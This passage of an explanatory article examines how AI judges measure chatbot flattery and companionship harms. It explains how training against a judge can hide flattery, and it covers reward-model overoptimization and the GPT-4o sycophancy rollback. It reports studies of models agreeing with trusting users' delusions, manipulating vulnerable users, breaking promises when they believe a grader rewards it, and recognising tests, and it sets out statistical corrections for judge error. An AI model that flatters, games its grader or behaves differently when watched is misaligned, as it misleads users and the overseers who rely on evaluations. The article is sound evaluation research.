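| No praise | 50% | 71.4% | 92.8% |
| **Actual flattery** | **30%** | **14.3%** | **6.1%** |
| **Flattery according to the judge** | **30%** | **12.0%** | **1.8%** |

Before training, the judge's estimate of the overall flattery rate was exactly right, because the deserved praise it wrongly flagged offset the flattery it missed. After five rounds of training, its estimate was less than a third of the true rate. Training cut actual flattery by four fifths, but it also removed nearly all the deserved praise.

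The judge didn't change, but it caught two thirds of the model's flattery before training and only one fifth after training. Checking the judge against human labels on replies from before training therefore doesn't show that it works on replies from after training.

Each change in the first round follows from one formula:

**change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and the selection weight**

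The selection weight is the factor by which a round multiplies the share of one kind of reply. About 70% of all replies survive a round, but only 50% of deserved praise does, so its weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, which lowers its share from 20% to 14.3%. The formula is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which also has a term for changes in traits as they are inherited.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that a grader scores highly. A trait that the grader doesn't score can become more or less common if it is correlated with what the grader does score. One experiment tracked internal features of a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. The researchers prevented training from altering those features directly, and the equation accurately described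 how the features' averages changed. Similarly, deserved praise falls in the invented example because the judge often confuses it with flattery.

Selection can mislead even without training. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 368 prompts, the number in INTIMA, and releases the one with the lowest flattery rate. If every version really flatters in 10% of replies and the results differ only by chance, the released version will score about 7% on average. On fresh replies, it will flatter in about 10%.

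### Earlier evidence from reward models

Researchers have seen this problem with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. People preferred the summaries after light training, but with much heavier training they liked them less, even though the predicted scores kept rising.

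Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized against the imitations. When they generated many answers and kept the one that an imitation scored highest, the true score followed this curve:

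**true score = d × (α − β × d)**

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The α term represents real improvement, and the β term represents the loss from exploiting the imitation's errors. The true score peaks when *d* equals α/(2β) and then declines, even though the imitation's score is still rising. The decline was less severe with larger imitations. These experiments didn't involve flattery or companionship, so the constants can't be applied to a behavioral judge, but the pattern explains why training on a judge's labels may help in small amounts but not in large ones.

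Irrelevant features of a response can sway judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this for judges of AI agents that operate computers. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

### Sycophancy toward selected users

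A model can also learn to be sycophantic only with users who reward sycophancy. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were there to watch them. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was skeptical of it. The model earned reward for agreeing with trusting users and for giving skeptical users a reasonable answer.

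Biddulph and Carroll compared two ways of raising this reward. They either trained a Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning or left the model unchanged and had a stronger model repeatedly rewrite its instructions. With both methods, the model agreed with the delusions of trusting users. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained why it treated users differently, but the rewritten instructions usually stated the strategy. Deleting the passages that stated it reduced the unwanted behavior.

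Most of the rewriting runs explicitly asked for strategies that exploit the reward, which made the instructions more likely to state such strategies openly. However, the researchers report that the instructions were still easier to monitor without that request. They also chose tasks simple enough for the model to exploit without reasoning, so the finding is less informative about strategies that take planning.

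In the study's small human check, two annotators each gave 120 labels, using the same rubrics as the judges that detected the behavior and open statements of it. The judges matched the annotators on 88% of labels (kappa 0.76), and the annotators matched each other on 93% (kappa 0.85). These figures cover several judges and three kinds of task, only one of them about sycophancy, so they don't show how well the sycophancy judge did on its own.

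A benchmark could easily miss targeted behavior like this. A model that endorsed every trusting user's delusion and no skeptical user's would be sycophantic in half of these conversations, but would show no sycophancy on a test whose users all sounded skeptical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), an earlier paper by Williams, Carroll and others, found similar behavior. Models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, and treated the rest appropriately. Manipulating that 2% every time would raise the overall manipulation rate by only two percentage points.

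The 2024 study also used model judges to filter out problematic replies during training. This helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The study is close to a direct test of training against a social-behavior judge. No one seems to have trained a chatbot against a flattery or companionship judge and then had people do a blind comparison of its replies from before and after.

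### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, although its release tests had looked good. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

One of the changes added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations didn't reveal the problem, and none of the tests used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

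OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy judge, so this wasn't a case of gaming one. The model became more sycophantic, which OpenAI wasn't measuring, while improving on what it did measure. A developer with a flattery judge could make the same mistake with a behavior outside that judge's definition, such as turning a writer against their writing group. OpenAI said afterward that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behavioral problems block a launch. That closes this gap, but it also gives developers a reason to select models by the scores that can block a launch.

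### When reasoning makes sycophancy harder to see

A model that reasons before answering may give in to users less often but argue better when it does give in. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a suggestion from the user or an authority, such as a Stanford professor. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it adopted the suggestion, which always differed from the answer the model had given without one. Each model answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

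The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five models but doubled it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models, so the rates themselves are probably a poor guide to current ones.

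Reasoning that led a model toward the suggestion often contained faulty calculations, contradictions or invented facts that supported the wrong answer. On questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, the model tended to give a one-sided argument. Feng and colleagues describe such arguments as deceptive, but the errors alone don't establish an intention to deceive. The length, grammar and emotional tone of the reasoning hardly changed.

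Feng and colleagues show that sycophancy can persist without the wording people associate with it, although they didn't study gaming, because they didn't train the models to avoid a judge. If a developer switched a chatbot to a reasoning version and the judge found less sycophancy, some of the drop could come from replies that are still sycophantic but now justify the user's view instead of just accepting it. The judge would have to check the argument to detect those replies.

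### Learning what the grader wants

The models discussed so far learned particular behaviors that a score rewards. A model could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect from ordinary test results, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one will both be honest when the grader rewards honesty.

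They separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewarded a behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. A second copy read documents with the positions reversed. The researchers then compared the copies:

**grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it and the other authority opposes it − rate when their positions are reversed**

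A single copy wouldn't be enough. A model given many documents about a behavior might show more of it just because it had recently been exposed to the topic, or because it inferred that users also wanted the behavior.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as reported in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

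| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise almost every time when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only its 9% might think it had become more honest than the early version. As Højmark and colleagues point out, testers then can no longer use a good score on an alignment test to tell a model with good values from one that says what the grader wants to hear.

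The method passed some sensible checks. The researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gaps in favor of the authority it had learned to please. But the o3 versions were unfinished models, and the tests covered coding style and honesty, so the results don't show that any released chatbot hides flattery from a judge.

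The result may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, so the evidence is modest, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has this result.

Researchers are now trying to predict when training will encourage traits such as reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework is meant to quantify these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking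 more likely. The intuition is that a trick for one task earns reward only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. Adding more kinds of conversation to a chatbot's training could therefore stop it from memorizing particular prompts but still encourage it to seek the grader's approval.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. This was one reason Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Anyone scoring only the final code would have concluded that these models put users first. The researchers chose striking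 transcripts, so these examples don't show how common the behavior is.

Checking a model's reasoning for mentions of a grader only partly helps detect reward-seeking. In the tests Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit this behavior, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

Companionship tests could make a model look safer than it is if the model recognizes that it is being tested. INTIMA's 368 prompts each open a conversation with an intense message from an imitation user, which a capable model might recognize as a test. It could then recommend calling a friend during the test, but fail to do so after three months of nightly conversations with a real person. A developer could look for this by labeling a sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, and comparing how often each behavior appears there and in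 the test. A difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, since real conversations are also longer and less dramatic. A more precise experiment would keep the user's request the same and vary only the signs that it came from a researcher.

### Telling improvement from gaming

No single check covers all these possibilities, because each changes a different part of the measurement.

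| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenarios, same judge | Fitting to particular prompts; a lucky choice of version | Wording that the judge misses in every scenario |
| New judge, same definition | Wording that only the training judge misses | Errors both judges share; unlabeled forms |
| New definition | Behavior that the training definition left out | Anything that neither definition covers |
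| Blind human review | Changed wording, unlabeled forms and lost warmth | Rare behavior; different conduct outside tests |

Unseen scenarios should differ in kind from the ones used in training, not just in names and details. A test for flattery should include trusting and skeptical users, good and bad work, and long conversations. Improvement on new material is encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that adding a small share of data on "beneficial traits" to otherwise standard training improved a model's alignment beyond that dataset. Real improvement would produce this pattern, but so could learning what graders generally like.

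The new judge should come from a different model family, because related judges are likely to share errors. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5-mini to supply the reward and mostly used GPT-5 to measure the behavior. This is better than using one judge for both, but the two models are related and may still share errors. The new judge also needs high construct sensitivity, since a judge that rarely changes its label after a meaningful edit would miss the same subtle flattery. The new definition should cover plausible substitutes for the old behavior, including siding with the user against absent critics.

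For blind human review, researchers would collect replies to the same messages from the old and new versions, shuffle them and hide which version produced each. Reviewers should see both flagged and unflagged replies, because gamed replies will mostly be among the unflagged. After five rounds in the invented example, about 5% of unflagged replies were flattering, so a sample of 50 would contain only two or three flattering replies and a sample of 400 would contain about 20.

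If the reviewers labeled perfectly, they would find that flattery had fallen by 24 percentage points, while the judge's rate had fallen by 28. About four points of the reported improvement would be gaming, and the rest would be real. The reviewers would discover the loss of deserved praise only if someone also asked them whether each reply left out something good about the story. They should read and rate the story before seeing either chatbot's reply, so that a flattering reply doesn't influence their rating.

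## How judge errors distort reported rates

Even if a judge treats every chatbot alike and nobody has trained a model against it, its ordinary mistakes change the rate it reports. Two numbers describe those mistakes: sensitivity, the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Their effect depends on how common the behavior is, so a judge that works well for common behaviors can be nearly useless for rare ones.

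### Why a rare behavior looks common

Let *p* be the true rate of a behavior, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the true cases and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of everything else, so it reports a rate *q*:

**q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)**

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 10,000 replies, of which 200 (2%) are flattering. It flags 170 of those 200, along with 490 of the other 9,800. The reported flattery rate is therefore 6.6%, and about three in four flags are false.

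If the developer then halves the true rate of flattery to 1%, the judge flags 85 flattering replies and 495 others, for a reported rate of 5.8%. The reported rate falls by only about an eighth because most of the flags are false, and the number of false flags hardly changes.

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 53.0% |

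The same formula, rearranged, explains the pattern:

**q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)**

The first term is the 5% rate the judge would report even if there were no flattery. The factor in the second term, known as Youden's J, is 0.80 here, so a 10-point gap between two chatbots shrinks to 8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 25%.

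### When the error rates differ between models

If a judge has the same error rates for two chatbots, it will understate the gap between them, but with enough replies it will still rank them correctly. If the error rates differ, for instance because the judge is related to one of the chatbots, it may exaggerate the gap or rank them wrongly.

Suppose chatbots A and B both flatter in 10% of replies, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for A but only 0.90 for B, perhaps because B's ordinary friendliness resembles flattery. The judge would label 13% of A's replies and 17.5% of B's as flattery, a 4.5-point gap caused entirely by the difference in specificity. If B's true rate fell to 7%, its measured rate would be 15.3%, still higher than A's.

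The judge's net error for one chatbot is its false flags minus its missed cases:

**net error = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) − p × (1 − Se)**

When both chatbots have a true rate of 10%, judge errors shift the reported rate by 3 points for A and 7.5 for B, which creates a false gap of 4.5 points. A single accuracy figure for both chatbots combined doesn't show this difference.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an example of this. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an AI judge, labeled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On 288 replies with reference labels, the scorer had a high F1 (a combination of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct) of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the acceptable replies under one prompt and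 33.3% under another.

Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. According to the scorer, telling a model that the user was confident in its knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels.

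The reference labels came from another language model, so the study can't show which set of labels a person would have endorsed. The false-positive rates are based on few cases (7 of 21 replies and 1 of 38), and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates across the prompts. The overstatement of 7 points on the matched pairs is better supported, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The same arithmetic would apply when comparing two chatbots.

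### Working back to the true rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the first formula for *p*:

**p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)**

In the flattery example, this gives (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.80, or 2%, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

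The correction is unreliable when the behavior is rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. Assuming a specificity of 0.94 gives an estimated true rate of 0.8%, while assuming 0.96 gives 3.2%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore distort the estimate more than any other error in the study. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-labeled replies that contain no flattery.

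Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's count and its error rates. Under a simplified version of their formula, hand-labeling 200 flattering and 200 non-flattering replies would give an interval from zero to about 5.8%. Increasing the non-flattering replies to 2,000 would narrow it to between 0.7% and 3.3%. Labeling additional flattering replies would barely help, because the judge's sensitivity has little effect on the result when the true rate is 2%.

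Two published studies corrected their rates using specificity estimates based on little data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates there were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 91 out of 94 (96.8%) and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier's reported rate was below 3.2%. Because that cutoff was estimated from only three errors, the right value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The study accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates when it calculated its intervals.

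### Correcting the total with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the flattery example, it works like this:

1. The judge labels all 10,000 replies and flags 6.6%.
2. People label 1,000 of the replies, chosen at random, and find 20 that are flattering.
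3. The researchers count the judge's flags on the same 1,000 replies. There are 66, so the judge overcounts by 46, or 4.6 percentage points.
4. They subtract this from the judge's overall rate, which leaves 2.0%.
5. They widen the interval, because another random 1,000 replies would have given a slightly different overcount.

The people in step 2 shouldn't see the judge's labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases the human labels toward the judge's.

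Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction and with a refinement called PPI++. Applying their variance formulas to the flattery example gives these approximate intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 6.6% | 6.1% to 7.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% | 0.2% to 3.8% |
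| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 2.0% | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | 1.2% to 2.8% |

The uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true rate. The researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge than by using either of the first two corrections. The judge makes more than twice as many mistakes in these replies as there are cases of flattery, so correcting for those mistakes adds more noise than the extra 9,000 labels remove.

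PPI++ avoids this by starting from the human labels and giving the judge only as much weight as it has earned:

**estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate in the sample)**

A weight (λ) of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best weight here is about 0.23. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

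Prediction-powered inference needs a random labeled sample, though. Because flattery is rare, researchers may want to use an existing labeled set in which half the replies are flattering. On such a set the judge would undercount by 5 points, since it misses 15% of the flattering half and wrongly flags 5% of the other. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to 6.6% and report 11.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the labeled set as on the replies being measured. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

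### Choosing which replies to label

Researchers can deliberately label more of the informative replies if they record each reply's chance of being chosen. Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), makes use of those chances. The researchers first train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other features, such as the reply's length. They then give every reply a corrected label. For replies that nobody labeled by hand, this is just the prediction. For the others, it is:

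**corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of being chosen**

The estimated rate is the average of the corrected labels. Dividing by a reply's chance of being chosen for hand-labeling lets each hand-labeled reply represent similar unchecked ones. The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, but accurate predictions narrow its confidence interval.

Suppose people label half of the judge's 660 flags and a tenth of the 9,340 unflagged replies, 1,264 in all. They would typically find 85 flattering replies among the flags and 3 among the rest. If the prediction is set to zero for every reply to keep the arithmetic simple, each of the 85 counts as two and each of the 3 as ten, which gives 170 + 30 = 200 flattering replies, or 2%. The interval is roughly 1.5% to 2.5%, compared with 1.2% to 2.8% if people had labeled 1,264 replies at random without using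 the judge. When a behavior is rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which replies people should check than for counting how many show the behavior.

Unflagged replies also need some chance of being selected for human checking. If people checked only the flagged replies, they would find a rate of 1.7% and overlook the cases the judge missed. The corrected labels can also be used in a regression, for example to test whether a chatbot flatters anxious users more than others.

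### How many human labels a study needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, subtitled "How Many Human Reviews Do You Need?", treats this as a planning problem. The answer depends on how many human labels would be enough without a judge (*n\**), how many replies the judge labels in total (*N*), and how well its labels predict human ones. The last is R², a squared correlation that runs from 0 to 1. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human labels gives:

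**human labels needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N/n\* − R²)**

If a study would need 200 human labels (*n\**) without a judge and R² is 0.70, adding 2,000 judge labels reduces the number of human labels needed to 65. With 400 judge labels, the study needs about 92. The number never falls below *n\** × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, no matter how many replies the judge labels.

The formula uses an R² estimated in a pilot study, so if the pilot overestimates R², the team will collect too few labels. R² also depends on how common the behavior is. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 has an R² of about 0.65 for a behavior found in half of all replies, but only about 0.20 for one found in 2%. At 0.20, the same study would need about 163 human labels instead of 65. A team that measured R² on an even mix of flattering and ordinary replies would therefore plan for far too few labels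 if flattery is rare in the replies it studies.

If the judge predicts human labels well for some replies and poorly for others, people should label more of the second kind. In one of Kim's examples, R² was 0.8 for half of 1,000 replies and 0.3 for the other half, and the plan that needed the fewest human labels used 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Such plans usually needed only slightly fewer labels than labeling the same share of each kind, though the reduction reached about 13% when the judge's reliability differed most.

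Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, derives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worthwhile if its R² is at least 0.4, because adding its labels then makes the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. By this standard, a judge that catches 85% of flattery and correctly passes 95% of other replies is barely usable when only 2% of replies are actually flattering.

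### Guidance on reporting

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for evaluators to report confidence intervals and mitigate judge error, but often don't name a method. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 are more specific.

Arawjo's main recommendation is to correct the judge's labels even when they agree closely with people's. In one simulation with yes-or-no labels, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which most researchers would consider excellent. Yet about 37% of tests on its uncorrected labels found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. High agreement doesn't prevent this because the few remaining errors can all favor the same side.

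Arawjo also asks researchers to choose the human-labeled replies at random and to keep them separate from any they used to improve the judge's prompt. Researchers should report how people chose and labeled the replies, how well the judge predicted their labels, and the corrected result with its interval. The suggested minimum of 30 human labels per condition is far too low for rare behaviors, since at a true rate of 2%, more than half of samples of that size would contain no cases.

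In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) also recommends that comparisons between models report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J separately for each model, with intervals. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favorable result.

### When the judge flags nothing

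If a company's judge finds no cases of isolation in 300 replies, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, even a perfect judge would find no cases in about one in 20 such tests. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of replies.

An imperfect judge raises the upper bound on the true rate. If the judge catches 60% of cases, a flagged rate of up to 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity is usually uncertain too. If the 60% comes from 12 detections in 20 known cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 39%, which would raise the bound to about 2.6%. With a sensitivity of 60%, showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 5,000 replies with no flags. These bounds treat the replies as independent. If the 300 replies came from only 30 prompts and each prompt always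 produced the same behavior, the bound would be nearly 10% even with a perfect judge.

A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 harmless replies, so a count of zero also suggests that this judge's specificity is above 0.95 on these replies. It may be very precise, or it may rarely flag anything.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on an AI agent that took food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix a reported rate of zero, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is.

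The system's AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check that passed or failed each conversation used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the judge's scores or notes. Anyone who reports a count of zero should therefore run known cases through the whole process, from conversation to published count, and confirm that the count includes them.

### What correction cannot repair

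All these methods estimate the rate that the human labelers would have reported if they had labeled every response, so they can't resolve a dispute about how to define the behavior. In the earlier worked example, changing the definition of flattery reversed the ranking of two models even though the judge had made no mistakes to correct.

Any bias in the human labels carries over into the corrected estimate. If the true rate of flattery is 2% and labelers miss half of it, the estimate will settle near 1%, and more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated studies of how a label varied with another trait, in which two coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. Correcting the automatic labels with the coders' majority vote produced 95% intervals that never contained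 the true value. The intervals became accurate when experts reviewed a random sample of the coders' work and the correction used their verdicts. Even then, any bias in the experts' verdicts carries over into the result.

Error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With a second judge, the same correction put Gemma 22 points behind. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so the shared error rates made the comparison worse. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma about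 14 points ahead instead of 4.8.

The same problem can affect two versions of one chatbot. In the earlier example of a developer who trained on the judge's labels, the judge reported a flattery rate of 1.8% after training, less than a third of the true rate. Correcting the 1.8% with the judge's error rates from before training gives a negative number, which the developer would probably report as zero. The developer therefore needs new human labels for each new version.

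A random sample represents only the collection it came from. If people label a random sample of the replies to INTIMA's prompts, they can use the labels to correct the judge's rate for those prompts, but not for long conversations with real users.

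## Which safety claims the labels can support

The same labels can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A judge that misses half of a chatbot's flattery can still find a clear example of it, but a low count from that judge doesn't show that flattery is rare.

The argument from a label to a safety claim has five premises: (1) the definition captures the behavior, (2) the judge applies the definition correctly, (3) the judge's errors don't favor one target model, (4) nobody has fitted the target model to the judge or the test, and (5) the test conversations resemble the use that the claim covers. The table shows which premises six common claims need, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

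| Claim | Premises | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior occurs | 1 | One flagged reply that people have read in context and confirmed |
| Model A shows it more than model B | 1, 3, 4 | The same conversations and the same unrelated judge for both, with some human labels for each model |
| A new version shows it less | 1, 3, 4 | New conversations, with blind human labels on replies from both versions |
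| It occurs at a given rate in real use | 1, 2, 5 | A random sample of real conversations, with human labels on a random part of it |
| It stays below a limit | 1, 2, 4, 5 | The same, plus an upper bound that allows for missed cases, updated when the model or its users change |
| It harms users | 1, 5 | An experiment or long-term study that measures what happens to people |

If people read a flagged reply and agree that it shows the behavior, they have established that the behavior occurs, even if the judge mislabels other replies. That is often enough for a developer to start looking for the cause.

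Judge errors matter less for comparing two chatbots than for estimating a rate, because errors that affect both chatbots equally don't change which one ranks higher. So premise 2 can partly fail as long as premise 3 holds. Premise 4 needs particular care when the comparison is between two versions of one chatbot, because the developer has usually seen the old version's labels while building the new one.

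A claim about the rate of a behavior in real use needs premise 2, or enough human labels to correct for the judge's errors. It doesn't need premise 3, because it concerns only one chatbot. For a claim that the rate is below a limit, the cases the judge misses matter most, because the claim is about how many cases exist, not just how many the judge found. This claim also needs premise 4, because a limit that can block a release gives the developer a reason to fit the model to the test.

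Even a perfect judge's labels could not show on their own that a chatbot harmed someone, because the judge reads what the chatbot wrote and the harm happens to a person. Researchers would need evidence of what happened to that person, which they could collect without a judge.

### Whether test conversations resemble real use

Most tests contain far more of the worrying conversations than real use does. That makes rare behavior easier to find, but the resulting percentage describes only the test. To get a rate for real use, researchers have to weight each type of conversation by how common it is:

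**rate in real use = sum, over all types of conversation, of (share of real use × rate within that type)**

In an invented example, two chatbots sometimes discourage users from seeing their friends.

| | Share of real use | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users in distress | 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |
| All conversations | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A test that used only isolated, distressed users would give rates of 30% for A and 20% for B. Both figures are far above the rates in real use, and they reverse the chatbots' ranking. Someone responsible for isolated users might still reasonably prefer B, but should say that the claim is about those users.

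The setting can matter as much as the mix of users. Researchers often test a model through a developer interface, without the memory of earlier chats or the instructions that a company adds in its own app. This may be why Klem and Peters got different results in the two settings. Tests also tend to be short, while the claim about lonely users concerns months of conversation.

A capable model may also recognize the test. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during test conversations and having a judge score whether awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts met the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model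 behave. For Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behavior, although tests seemed largely distinguishable from real use in the model's internal representations.

The most direct evidence is a random sample of real conversations, collected with users' permission. Companies hold most real conversations, so outside researchers often rely on ones that people agreed to share. Those people may not be typical, but they wrote the messages for their own reasons.

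### What EUDAIMONIA can support

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. It is a good case for an audit because it reports much more validation than most benchmarks. The researchers started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. A series of judges, from cheap to expensive, searched the opening exchanges for replies that broke one of nine rules. The rules prohibit flattering the user, inventing a personal life, posing as a replacement for human company and similar conduct.

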